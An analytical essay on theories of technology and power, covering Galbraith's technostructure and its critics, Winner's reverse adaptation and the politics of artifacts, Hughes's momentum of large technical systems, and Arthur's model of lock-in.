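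This account shows how an organisation's leaders can lose control of it without anyone seizing power. It also partly answers Melman's complaint about talk of runaway systems, because it identifies the people who make the decisions. But Galbraith understates the power that remains at the top. A president who cannot judge whether the toaster will work can still close the division that makes it. Galbraith himself says that leaders choose who sits on the committees, and that this is perhaps their most important function.

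### Growth and the revised sequence

According to Galbraith, the technostructure's first aim is to be left alone. Outsiders have little reason to interfere while a company earns enough to pay the usual dividend and finance its own investment. Losses bring in bankers and angry shareholders, whereas extra profits go to investors the specialists have never met. The specialists therefore avoid large risks and, once earnings are adequate, try to increase sales, because a growing firm offers more jobs and promotions. They also value technical achievement for its own sake. Governments wanted economic growth too, so employees could feel that they were serving the country by expanding the firm. Galbraith suspected that society valued growth partly because its corporations did.

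As evidence he cites Monsen, Chiu and Cooley, who studied large firms between 1952 and 1963 and found that manager-controlled firms earned consistently lower returns on capital than firms in which owners kept a substantial stake. We would expect this if managers gave up profit for growth, but also if they were less careful with other people's money.

In what Galbraith calls the *accepted sequence*, the one described in economics textbooks, consumers show what they want by what they buy, and firms respond. In the *revised sequence*, a firm decides what to make and then uses design, advertising and credit to get people to buy it. Affluence makes this possible. A hungry man will spend his last dollar on food regardless of advertising, but a comfortable one may be persuaded that he needs an electric toothbrush. Galbraith says that both sequences operate at once and that customers can still refuse,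 so his claim about produced needs is weaker than Marcuse's. Businesses often opposed rules on advertising or car safety in the name of the consumer's freedom to choose. Galbraith replies that if the seller has already shaped the choice, the rules mainly limit the seller's freedom to manage the customer.

Galbraith had made a related argument in *The Affluent Society* in the 1950s. According to the economics website Econlib, Friedrich Hayek agreed that people are born with few wants beyond food, shelter and sex, but replied that they also learn to enjoy music and literature, and nobody thinks these unimportant because they are learned. Hayek is right that a learned want can be worth satisfying, but he doesn't address the narrower point that a firm with an expensive factory to keep busy has a self-interested reason to teach people to want what it makes.

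Galbraith did not think people had to accept corporate rule. He placed his hopes in what he called the educational and scientific estate. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described its members as products of the corporate economy who alone could distance themselves from it. In 1985, after several years of the Reagan administration, Galbraith was less confident of their influence.

### Solow's review

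The MIT economist Robert Solow attacked the book in *The Public Interest* in autumn 1967, and Galbraith replied in the same issue. According to Limited Inc's blog post *the sovereign and the sovereign consumer* (2012), Solow doubted that Galbraith's grand observations amounted to a scientific method. As Galbraith later recalled, Solow also thought that firms still largely maximised profits, that the technostructure was an insubstantial idea, and that advertising by rivals such as the car-hire firms Hertz and Avis cancels out. Solow also predicted that economists would ignore the book because they were "determined little thinkers". Galbraith answered that specialising in small questions was no excuse for leaving large errors alone. The argument continued into the next year, when Solow (1968), in *The truth further refined*, described himself as politically biased in Galbraith's favour, so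 the quarrel was not simply between left and right.

On advertising, Galbraith replied that if Solow were right, cigarette advertisements would have no effect on smoking. This is a fair point about total demand for a product, but a planning firm also needs to predict sales of its own product, which rivals' campaigns make harder. Ford had tooled up to make Mustangs, so general enthusiasm for cars would not have been enough. A few years earlier, buyers had rejected the Edsel, another car Ford had promoted heavily. Galbraith foresaw that critics would mention the Edsel and called it an exception to the usual success, but failure is so expensive in his theory that even a few such exceptions would matter a great deal.

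### Demsetz's statistical tests

The economist Demsetz (1974) complained in *Searching for the New Industrial State* that hardly anyone had checked whether the system Galbraith described existed. He looked for features that should mark a strong technostructure: large size, heavy use of capital, extensive advertising, few competitors and substantial defence work.

He first tested whether such firms sacrifice profits for sales. He sampled seventy companies, thirty from among the largest in the country and forty chosen at random. For each company he took the average annual growth of sales from 1958 to 1970 and subtracted the average return on shareholders' equity. If Galbraith was right, the difference should have been greater where the technostructure was stronger. None of the 24 results supported Galbraith, and where size or advertising had a significant effect, it was in the opposite direction.

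Demsetz then examined 375 industries over the same period to see whether planning had made them more stable, measured mainly by fluctuations in employment. Advertising and military sales were unrelated to stability, and so was capital intensity in 13 of 18 tests. Industries dominated by a few firms had less stable employment than others, again contrary to the theory. In earlier work he had found that the shares of thirteen big defence contractors were about 21 per cent riskier between 1949 and 1964 than random portfolios of thirteen shares, although Galbraith had described the weapons business as nearly riskless.

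The sales test counts against the claim that large firms put growth first. However, it assumes that all the firms had similar opportunities, and an already enormous company may find it hard to grow quickly. The stability test is less damaging. Galbraith had said that a firm can lay off manual workers just by posting a notice, but tries to keep its specialists together. Total employment could therefore swing widely while the technostructure stayed intact. Similarly, a volatile share price hurts shareholders more than engineers. Even so, if planning worked as well as Galbraith thought, it should have had some visible effect on all these figures.

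### Which links held

Later events damaged the theory more than either critic did. A fiftieth-anniversary article on the economics blog Digitopoly (2017) called Galbraith's worries about corporate power "largely wrong". From the 1970s Japanese companies took customers from American makers of cars and steel. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to about 20 per cent, and firms that needed to borrow were again dependent on lenders. Investors also began to buy companies against the wishes of their managers.

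In his introduction to the 1985 edition, Galbraith admitted that he had not foreseen Japanese competition or the wave of takeovers. He had also overlooked how organisations decline with age, as executives come to promote people who resemble themselves. He still thought takeovers confirmed his view, because they showed managers' appetite for growth. That describes the executives who assembled conglomerates in the 1960s, but not the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, in which a raider could borrow money, buy up the shares and dismiss the management. Adequate profits no longer protected a firm from outsiders who believed its profits could be higher.

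His son James, also an economist, defends the theory in a foreword to the 2007 edition of the book. He argues that Japan succeeded through a planning system of its own, which had moved into the American market, and not through free markets. The Reagan government responded with negotiated limits on Japanese exports. This argument defends well the claim that carmakers have to plan, but it also implies that their plans can fail. If two companies each build a factory to supply the same customers, at least one of them will sell less than it planned. The elder Galbraith had shown why a firm with a great deal at stake would want to control its market, but he too readily assumed that it could.

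The early steps of Galbraith's argument have therefore held up best. Complex products still take years of work by many specialists and large sums of money, and mistakes are expensive. Companies still respond by buying suppliers and signing long contracts, and governments still bear much of the risk of developing weapons. The argument failed where it claimed that these precautions would protect companies from the market. American carmakers' advertising, for example, did not stop their customers from buying Japanese cars.

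The technostructure's hold on power also proved less secure than Galbraith expected, though his rule about scarcity helps explain why. In a footnote to the later edition, he allows that power may return to the suppliers of capital when high interest rates make money hard to get. Specialists still know things that owners and presidents do not, but this protects them only while the firm needs no outside money and its owners leave it alone. Winner later extended Galbraith's account of the corporation to large technical systems of every kind, many of which have no shareholders or foreign rivals.

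## Winner on reverse adaptation and the politics of artifacts

Winner, who studied political theory at Berkeley, traces *Autonomous Technology* to a speech given there in December 1964. The speaker told students to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine and make it stop. Galbraith had asked who holds power in an economy of large organisations. Winner thought the answer mattered less than people supposed, because anyone who ran a large technical system would have to make much the same decisions. He wanted to know what happens to people's purposes once they depend on such systems.

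### Technological drift

People adopt most innovations one at a time and for narrow reasons, but the effects combine in ways that nobody planned. Winner calls this *technological drift*. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s the Skolts began to use snowmobiles instead of skis and dogsleds. They could now round up the reindeer in a single drive, so they stopped spending the winter close to the animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Families who could not afford a snowmobile and its upkeep sold their animals and gave up herding, and a society of near equals soon became clearly unequal. The Skolts had adopted the snowmobile for its speed and did not foresee these effects.

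Drift is a problem for the usual theory of democratic politics, in which people who stand to lose from a change organise and bargain. Under drift, they often find out that they are losing only after the change has happened, when they can ask for compensation but can no longer prevent the harm.

Some effects are impossible to foresee, but Winner thinks many others surprise people only because nobody looked for them. City officials, for example, could have predicted that traffic would get louder and set limits before the noise damaged anyone's health. He says unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning the original plan seldom contains anything to prevent them. Modern societies tolerate this because they also expect unplanned benefits, and he calls the result a "voluntary determinism".

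This habit is less fixed than he suggests. Since 1938 American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and drug research has not stopped. Governments can evidently require companies to look for harms in advance for one class of products, if they accept some delay.

### The technological imperative

A car is of little use without fuel, repair shops and roads, and each of these has requirements of its own. Winner argues that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it, a requirement he calls the *technological imperative*. New techniques also create new shortages. Donor hearts, for example, became scarce only after surgeons learned to transplant them.

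Governments that want to industrialise sometimes study countries that have already done so and begin to change their institutions before the factories arrive. Winner remarks that, in a sense, the effects then come before the cause. He compares having a technology to having a child, because in both cases one decision commits people to many others they cannot list in advance.

The imperative can also feel like a moral duty. Once people rely on electricity for heat, light and food, anyone who questions the need for another power station seems foolish or malicious. But people need warm houses, and they can get them by adding insulation as well as by burning more fuel. The imperative binds only those who keep to the means they first chose, so its force depends on how hard it would be for them to change. Winner accepts that it follows from an original choice, though he says less about how often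 people can revise that choice.

### Reverse adaptation in people

*Reverse adaptation* is Winner's name for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". This is the opposite of the common-sense order, in which people decide what they want and then look for a tool that will provide it. Reverse adaptation occurs in both individuals and large systems.

In individuals, reverse adaptation begins when standards that make sense at work spread to the rest of life. Speed and efficiency are good qualities in an assembly line, but speed-reading courses apply them to books, as if the purpose of reading were to take in as many words per minute as possible. Nietzsche advised readers to take a walk and think about what they had found. Winner also cites the psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people and concluded that technological society demands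 a "dictatorship of the ego", in which problem-solving and self-control crowd out play and fantasy.

General wishes also turn into wishes for particular equipment. Someone who wants to travel comes to want a car, and therefore the whole network of suppliers and roads that cars need. Winner jokes that each time he switches on his typewriter, he votes for everything the electricity company does.

His clearest example is standardised testing in American schools, which was designed to find out what pupils had learned but ended up changing what they learned. A computer can mark only answers given by filling in squares on a sheet. Colleges used the results to select students, so pupils spent much of their last years at school practising for the tests, and teachers spent less time on writing, which the tests did not measure. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that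 if the College Board did not require writing, schools would not value it.

The example describes a real mechanism, but it also shows people noticing the problem and correcting it for a time. After enough people complained about what its main admissions test left out, the College Board added an essay in 2005. It dropped the essay for most students in 2021.

### Five patterns in large systems

Winner's argument about systems starts from Galbraith's account of planning. He adds that outsiders might also change the purpose of a large network, so its managers have a reason to control that purpose as well as their suppliers and customers. He lists five ways they do so.

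The simplest is to control the market. Winner relies on Galbraith's examples, such as General Motors and U.S. Steel, and calls it nostalgic to think that markets keep such firms in check. Competition from Japanese carmakers did later check General Motors.

Managers also influence the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Railways, oil companies and public utilities have often dominated the commissions set up to watch them. Standard Oil spent millions of dollars fighting pollution laws, and the Food and Drug Administration let food companies use additives that nobody had tested properly. Winner thinks the best examples are public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which could largely write its own instructions. The Corps has no shareholders, so the desire for profit cannot fully explain this kind of influence.

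When an organisation has done what it was founded to do, its leaders may look for a new mission. After landing astronauts on the Moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, flights to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. Winner noticed that the argument for every project was that the country must not break up such a fine team of people and equipment. Aircraft companies argued similarly for new bombers, and the cities where they employed people agreed.

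In another pattern, the system shapes the needs it serves. Marcuse had called many modern needs false, which raised the question of who was entitled to judge. Winner avoids this question. A man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener does feel the need, but it is not *autonomous*, because it comes partly from a sales campaign. Historians can investigate where a want came from without deciding whether people ought to have it.

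Finally, managers can use a crisis to justify expansion. The crisis may be a threat, as when the Defense Department announces that a "gap" has opened between American and foreign weapons. This works best when the military on each side can point to what the other is doing. The crisis may also be a shortage, as when power companies warned of an energy crisis while they spent millions advertising appliances that used more power. Winner accepts that a shortage may be real. He objects that the company often controls most of the information about it, so outsiders can confirm that supplies are low but can't easily ask about alternatives.

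These patterns plausibly describe what managers try to do, but it is less clear how often they succeed. Winner cites the American supersonic airliner and the anti-ballistic missile programme as projects whose backers needed them more than the country did. But Congress stopped paying for the airliner in 1971, and the United States closed its only missile-defence site in 1976. NASA got its shuttle, but the agency's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. Winner acknowledges that the patterns are not universal, and predicts only that they will become more important as large systems spread. He suggests that researchers could test this by working out how much of the federal budget goes to purposes that people chose independently and how much to purposes that the systems generated. He did not attempt this, and it would be hard because the same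 bomber may serve both kinds of purpose.

### Whether it matters who is in charge

A critic such as Melman would say that these are just cases of powerful people serving their own interests. Winner replies that people with quite different interests end up doing the same things, and his main evidence is the Russian Revolution.

Shortly before the Bolsheviks took power, Lenin wrote in *State and Revolution* that workers would run industry and take turns supervising it. Engineers would keep working as before, but would obey the workers instead of the capitalists. Lenin thought modern methods had made administration simple enough for anyone who could read and do basic arithmetic. He also wanted Russia to adopt Taylor's scientific management. Winner argues that these aims conflicted, because complex industry needs more specialists and supervision as it advances. The division of labour that Lenin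 hoped to abolish therefore became more elaborate. Half a century later, the Soviet Union had greatly increased production and largely forgotten workers' control.

This is suggestive, but one country's history is not enough evidence to separate the effects of machinery from those of, among other things, war, economic crisis and the leaders' personalities, all of which Winner mentions. The Bolsheviks also suppressed rival parties and independent unions, which might have defended workers' control. They could have run the same factories under a less dictatorial government. The case supports the claim that a change of owners does not by itself change how people work, but it does not show that every government would have had to do the same.

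Winner also disagrees with Ellul about where power ends up. Ellul expected the state to coordinate all techniques from a single centre. Winner points out that if large systems are good at resisting outside control, they should be able to resist the state too. He expects power to stay divided among them, with the state mostly supplying what they require. This does not depend on rule by experts, because any senator can see that a region needs jobs and electricity and will usually vote accordingly.

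### The car and its driver

Winner claims that "the relationship between car and driver" has become problematic, so that the driver's wishes no longer explain very well where the car goes. He does not think that the car has no driver or that it drives itself.

He illustrates this with the outbreak of the First World War, as told by the historian Barbara Tuchman. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered the German army to mobilise. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and told his chief of staff, Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that "it cannot be done". The Kaiser did not know how to change the plan he had started. Officers had spent a year preparing the timetables, and just one of the forty army corps needed 6,010 railway cars.

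Tuchman, however, cites evidence that the army could have altered the plan. Winner mentions this but says it was no comfort to the Kaiser. The evidence matters considerably to the theory because, if Moltke was wrong, the Kaiser was defeated by a subordinate whose word he could not check, and a better-informed ruler might have overruled him. Complexity would still have contributed by making the Kaiser dependent on Moltke, but the trains would not have made the plan impossible to change.

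Complexity also makes it harder to blame anyone. Winner discusses Lieutenant William Calley, who stood trial for the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. Calley's lawyers argued that he was a tiny part of the army's vast mechanism, while his superiors said they could not know everything that happened in the field. Winner does not accept these excuses, but he observes that large organisations produce many of them, and he doubts that teaching ethics to engineers will help much if they then work in such organisations.

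### Epistemological Luddism

Towards the end of the book Winner turns to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel the monster is gentle at first, but Victor Frankenstein runs away on the night it comes to life and leaves it to manage on its own. The films instead explain the harm it does by giving it a criminal's brain. Winner thinks societies have treated their technologies much as Victor treats the monster. He argues that technology is a form of legislation, since a road network or a telephone system sets the terms on which people live, and does so for longer than most laws. Yet people adopt such systems with very little debate.

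Winner's remedy is *epistemological Luddism*. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Winner credits them with sensibly asking whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. He wants people to disconnect a technology for a time, rather than smash it, to find out what it does to them ("epistemological" means that the purpose is knowledge). A group might agree to live without cars, television or telephones and record what its members miss. The staff of a school or factory might unplug part of its equipment and study the confusion that follows, after which they could decide whether to restore the old arrangement or try another. He adds that when a system breaks down, the best experiment may be not to repair it.

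The method should work well for devices that a group can give up together, but less well for one person acting alone. Someone who gives up the telephone while everyone else keeps it learns what it is like to be cut off, not what life would be like without telephones. Giving up a water supply or a power grid could be dangerous, and Winner rules out anything that would put lives at risk, so the method mostly cannot be used on the largest systems. Sometimes the experiment happens by accident. When governments closed offices in 2020, many firms found that their staff did not need to travel to work every day, and some never went back to requiring it.

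Winner also suggests rules for new technologies. They should be understandable to non-experts, designed with the help of the people they affect, and easy to change later. He admits that this advice sounds utopian, because other systems are already in place.

### The bridges of Long Island

Three years later, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner gave the idea of technology as legislation its best-known form. He argued that the design of a thing can settle a dispute in a community, much as a law can. His most famous example was the roughly two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York City's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, supposedly had them built low so that buses could not pass under them. Poor and black New Yorkers, who often travelled by bus, would then have struggled to reach Jones Beach, the public park he had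 created.

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) went back to the source, Robert Caro's biography of Moses. As far as Joerges could find, the claim about Moses's intention rested on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured a bridge decades later and found it cleared the kerb by only eleven feet.

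Joerges gave several reasons to doubt the story. Planners intended American parkways for pleasure driving and generally excluded buses and lorries from them, so Moses would have had little choice about the buses. Higher bridges would have cost much more. Ordinary roads also led to the beaches. But Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, and Joerges thought Moses quite capable of the motive that Caro described and called him "an undemocratic scoundrel".

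The ban on buses weakens the evidence about what Moses wanted, but the height of the bridges still matters. Legislators could quickly repeal the ban, but the buses would still not fit under the bridges. Winner's general point was that a structure can keep a policy in force after people have stopped supporting it, and this would be true of the bridges even if Moses had only been trying to save money. However, the case can no longer serve as a clear example of somebody deliberately building prejudice into a structure.

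Joerges also asked why scholars had repeated the story so often without checking it. In one German article, Moses had become an architect and the parkways had become autobahns that were the only way to the beach. In a reply in the same journal, *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999), Woolgar and Cooper classed the story among the field's "urban legends". Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999) that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. Winner has kept to that account. In the preface to the second edition of his essays, *A Baleia e o Reator (prefácio segunda edição)*, he again cites Koppelman, but places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway rather than the parkways.

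### Machines that take sides

The essay has other examples that do not depend on Moses. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines at his reaper factory in Chicago, at a cost of about $500,000. The machines made worse castings than skilled workers did, and at a higher cost. But unskilled men could operate them, which let McCormick get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised the local union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. Winner takes the story from the historian Robert Ozanne.

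The McCormick case is good evidence against Ellul's view that efficiency decides which method people use, since McCormick paid more for a worse product. It is weaker evidence that politics can be built into a machine, because the machines' effect remained after they were gone. In that respect they worked more like hired strike-breakers than like a low bridge.

The mechanical tomato harvester is a better case because it involved no plot. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit, and they bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. The researchers wanted to harvest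 tomatoes cheaply, and the harm to small growers did not require anyone to intend it. Winner concludes that in such cases "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance", because research, investment and large-scale farming already supported one another.

Some of those jobs might have disappeared anyway. In 1964 the United States ended the programme that had brought in Mexican farm workers, and growers badly wanted a replacement. To show that the design itself favoured large farms, we would need to know whether the university could have developed a cheaper machine that small growers could share. Still, Joerges's criticism does not undermine the example, and he acknowledges in a footnote that Winner considered cases like this more important than deliberate ones.

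Joerges objects more broadly that power lies in people's rights over things and hardly ever in the shape of those things. This fits the harvester and the moulding machines quite well. McCormick could use his machines against the union because he owned the factory and could dismiss whom he liked. But shape can matter alongside rights. Small growers had every right to buy a harvester, but it was too expensive and too large for them. Winner later complained that constructivists, who stress how differently people can interpret a technology, tend to overlook people who lose out in this way.

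### Technologies that may require a kind of rule

The essay also considers technologies that are political whatever their designers intended, because they need a particular form of authority. Friedrich Engels had argued that a factory, a railway and a ship at sea cannot run unless some people give orders and others obey, and Lenin had quoted him with approval. Winner distinguishes technologies that strictly require a certain kind of authority from those that only fit better with one kind than with another. He also distinguishes authority inside the technical system from authority in the society around it.

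The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest case of a strict requirement. No government can safely let each soldier decide when to use one, so the bomb requires a rigid chain of command. Solar power illustrates the looser relation. Households and towns can run solar panels themselves, which suits a decentralised democracy, but a large company or a dictatorship can use them too.

Nuclear power is a harder case. Winner took seriously the warning that if industry began to recycle plutonium on a large scale, governments would have to guard it so closely that they might override civil liberties. Joerges attributes to him the stronger view that nuclear plants and democracy are incompatible. France counts against that view, because it has generated most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s and reprocesses spent fuel to recover plutonium, yet its voters regularly remove their governments.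 The French state did build its reactors with little public debate, and it guards them strictly. Nuclear plants therefore do seem to need strict discipline inside, but in France that discipline has not spread to the whole political system.

Winner concluded that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because money, equipment and habit soon commit them to their initial choices.

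## Hughes on the momentum of large technical systems

The American historian Thomas Hughes (1923–2014) studied in detail how the early freedom that Winner described shrinks. *Networks of Power* (Hughes, 1983) traces how small lighting systems in the United States, Germany and England grew into regional electricity networks between 1880 and 1930. Other historians can check his conclusions against company accounts, laws and maps.

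Hughes studied the *large technical system*, a network of equipment, organisations, laws and skills that works as a whole. An electric system in this sense includes generators and cables, but also the power company, its bankers, the commission that regulates it and the colleges that train its engineers. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) notes that scholars have never agreed on a stricter definition.

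### How systems grow

Hughes divided the history of a large technical system into five overlapping phases, with different people in charge as it aged. Inventors who also run businesses, such as Thomas Edison, lead during *invention and development*. In *technology transfer*, promoters and financiers take the system to other places, as Edison's agents took his from New York to London and Berlin. Managers lead during *growth* and then *momentum*, when the system has become hard to redirect. At *maturity* the main problems are raising money and changing the law, so financiers and consulting engineers take over.

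Hughes called this a loose model and expected others to revise it. Johannesburg, for example, does not fit it well, because its power system did not grow slowly out of city lighting. Between 1905 and 1914 a company with British and German owners built one of the world's largest power schemes there, almost entirely for the gold mines.

The parts of a system develop unevenly, and Hughes called a part that has fallen behind and holds back the rest a *reverse salient*. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traced the term to a lecture on the battle of Verdun, where the French concentrated on correcting a dangerous bulge in their line. For Edison, the reverse salient was at first the filament, which burned out too quickly. Later it was the cost of sending direct current over any distance. At ten times the voltage, a line can carry the same power with a tenth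 of the current, which cuts the heat loss to a hundredth because the loss grows with the square of the current. Transformers made it easy to raise the voltage of alternating current, which the industry eventually adopted.

The idea also gives a different explanation of simultaneous invention, which Ogburn took as a sign that inventions are inevitable. Inventors working on the same system can all see which part is lagging, so several are likely to solve the same problem at about the same time. But they have that problem only because people chose to build that system. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) argues that direct current could also have succeeded if engineers had made the right breakthroughs. Some long-distance lines now use high-voltage direct current, though they depend on equipment that didn't exist in the 1890s.

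### Berlin, London and Chicago

Engineers in all three cities knew the same physics and could buy similar machines, but they built very different systems. Chicago and Berlin each had a few large power stations, while London had many small ones. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his later book *American Genesis*, Hughes adds that the companies looked for different customers. Those in Chicago sold cheap power to ordinary households, those in Berlin mainly supplied industry and transport, and those in London sold expensive light to hotels, public buildings and the rich.

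London's electricity system was fragmented because its local government was divided among many authorities. A large network would have crossed the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities, which could not have regulated it. Some of these authorities had also invested in their own gasworks or small power stations. In 1905 the engineer Charles Merz supported a bill to unify the city's supply, but it did not pass. In *Managing Change*, Hughes reports that David Lloyd George, the future prime minister, told Merz that electricity supply was a matter of politics and not engineering.

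The comparison is good evidence against technological determinism, since the same invention took different forms in different cities. The effect of this difference on industry is less clear. The 2020 essay says that poor supply held back London's industry while Chicago's output rose quickly. But Chicago was a young city growing fast for many other reasons.

Hughes summed up Chicago as "the dominance of technology" and London as "the primacy of politics". Spinuzzi (2004), in *Reading :: Networks of Power*, objects that Hughes's own evidence shows the two to be inseparable. In Chicago, for example, Samuel Insull, who ran the main power company, used his political influence to enlarge the area he was allowed to serve, and he campaigned for the state, rather than cities and counties, to regulate power companies. Politics mattered as much in Chicago as in London, but in Chicago it favoured the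 large system.

### Load factor

Insull had been Edison's secretary before he took over a small Chicago company in 1892. His main problem was that he could not store electricity economically. A power company needs enough generators for the busiest moment of the year, and it pays interest on them even when they are idle. The *load factor*, the average load divided by the peak load, measures how fully the company uses its generators.

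Suppose a small station has a peak load of 1,000 kilowatts and sells 7,200 kilowatt-hours a day. Its average load is 7,200 divided by 24, or 300 kilowatts, so its load factor is 30 per cent. If interest on the equipment is $360 a day, that comes to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a factory then agrees to take 600 kilowatts during the twelve quietest hours, the station can double its sales to 14,400 kilowatt-hours without adding generators, which raises the load factor to 60 per cent and lowers the interest cost to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

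Insull therefore looked for customers who would use power when others did not. He offered them lower rates, and in 1909 he opened an Electric Shop to promote household appliances and electric machinery. Utility salesmen pushed irons, fans and refrigerators. Hughes calls this "social manipulation". It closely resembles Winner's reverse adaptation because the company was fitting people's habits to its generators, although its customers also got cheaper electricity.

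Insull had the same reason to expand over a wider area. If a residential district needs 1,000 kilowatts in the evening and 200 at noon, and a factory district needs the reverse, two separate companies would need 2,000 kilowatts of generators between them, but one company serving both would need only 1,200. Hughes thought this search for diverse customers was a major reason technical systems grow, and that critics who saw only greed had missed it. The two motives are hard to separate, though, since selling power during quiet hours was also profitable.

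The load factor doesn't justify every kind of growth. After the Second World War, power companies sold air conditioners, which created a new peak on hot summer days. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) similarly says that today's rising demand, including demand from data centres, can lower the cost per unit where supply is cheap and the network is used efficiently, but can raise prices where supply is tight or companies have to invest heavily.

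### What momentum consists of

Hughes wrote that a system with momentum has "mass, velocity, and direction". Its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is the goals its people pursue. Most of his account concerns mass, which begins with equipment that investors have already paid for. By the mid-1920s Insull's companies represented nearly $3 billion in property and had about 600,000 shareholders, all with an interest in keeping the system going.

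People's skills and organisations add to the mass. Between 1870 and the First World War, the number of engineers graduating each year in the United States rose from 100 to 4,300. Corporations hired engineering teachers as consultants and equipped the schools' laboratories, so students learned to solve the problems of existing systems. This training also helps to keep a system developing in the same direction. Hughes observed that large companies mostly support *conservative* inventions, which correct reverse salients, while *radical* inventions, which would start a different system, tend to come from outsiders. Laws add to the mass too, as when an exclusive licence to serve a city protects a company from newcomers.

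Insull's downfall shows how little a system may depend on the person who built it. His holding companies collapsed in the Depression, and in 1932 bankers made him resign from more than sixty corporations. But every electric and gas company he had managed survived, because customers still needed power and the plants still worked.

A power system's momentum consists of the reasons many people have to keep working for it and paying for it. The comparison with physics is misleading in one respect, because a moving body keeps going unless something stops it, whereas a power system would fail within hours if people stopped tending it. This difference makes the idea more useful, because a historian can ask what each group would lose if the system changed.

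### Petrol from coal

Hughes had introduced the idea of momentum in a 1969 article about German chemists who turned coal into petrol by combining it with hydrogen at high pressure (*hydrogenation*). *Syntetisk bensin*, a Swedish history of synthetic fuel, notes that his starting point was the Nuremberg trial of managers from IG Farben, the chemical combine that BASF had joined in 1925. Hughes wanted to know how the company came to work with the Nazis, who had once attacked it.

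Hughes's explanation began with BASF's experience of high-pressure chemistry. BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung* lists three large high-pressure processes: ammonia in 1913, methanol in 1923, and petrol from coal at the Leuna works in 1927. Engineers who had mastered the difficult equipment for one product had good reason to look for another. Germany also had plenty of coal but little oil. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) explains that German scientists and engineers wanted to ensure that the country never lacked liquid fuel.

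Farben's petrol was very expensive, and the discovery of the huge East Texas oil field in 1930 made ordinary petrol cheaper still. HKW's *The Magnifying Glass* says the cost nearly ended the project. But Farben had already spent enormous sums and had a plant and a trained staff that it did not want to lose. According to the trial record in the Mazal Library, two of its managers visited Hitler in 1932, while the Nazi press was attacking the programme. He assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support the programme. On 14 December 1933 his government guaranteed the price and quantity of Farben's petrol. The regime included hydrogenation in its four-year plan of 1936, and the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the plants with keeping Germany fighting in the Second World War.

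Momentum explains well why Farben wanted a guaranteed buyer, but not why the new government wanted the fuel, which had much more to do with rearmament. Hydrogenation also had a peaceful use. From 1929 Farben and its American partner, Standard Oil, shared patents for hydrogenation plants at Leuna and in Louisiana, where the Americans hoped to get more petrol out of crude oil. Farben's managers could also have closed the plant and accepted the loss, although momentum made that choice expensive.

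### Between determinism and constructivism

In 1987 Hughes edited a collection, *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, with Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch, two leading social constructivists. Social constructivism holds that social groups and their interests determine a technology's form and success. Zachary (2015) describes the three editors as urging scholars to see invention as both shaped by society and shaping it.

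Hughes gave more weight to a system's age than other constructivists did. He thought constructivism described young systems best, because few people depend on them yet and their form can still change. Society continues to influence a system as it grows, but the system increasingly shapes society, so determinism becomes a better description. In the American Heritage interview, he spoke of a "burden of technological history", meaning that people live with equipment that others designed for different purposes. Americans, for example, kept driving large cars long after the cheap fuel that suited such cars had begun to run short.

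Sovacool and colleagues call momentum soft determinism. It is not determinism in Bimber's strict sense, because people can still change an old system if they commit enough resources. Hughes explains when and why technology's influence grows.

The theory becomes circular, however, if historians say that a system lasted because it had momentum, but infer the momentum only from the fact that it lasted. To avoid this, they need to measure invested capital, trained staff and legal protection first, and then see whether systems with more of these are harder to change. Separating age from size would also help, since London's small electric companies grew old without becoming powerful.

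### The economists' model of lock-in

Economists reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler model. In 1983 Brian Arthur circulated a working paper at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. He published it in 1989, after fourteen rewrites. Arthur was interested in technologies that become more valuable as more people use them. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

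Suppose that two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Half of them prefer A by 10 units and half prefer B by 10, and they arrive in random order. Each also gains 0.5 units for every earlier user of the technology they choose. Someone who prefers B will nevertheless choose A if

0.5 × (users of A − users of B) > 10,

that is, once A leads by more than 20 users. From then on everyone chooses A, whatever they would have preferred, and its lead can only grow. This is *lock-in*. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead.

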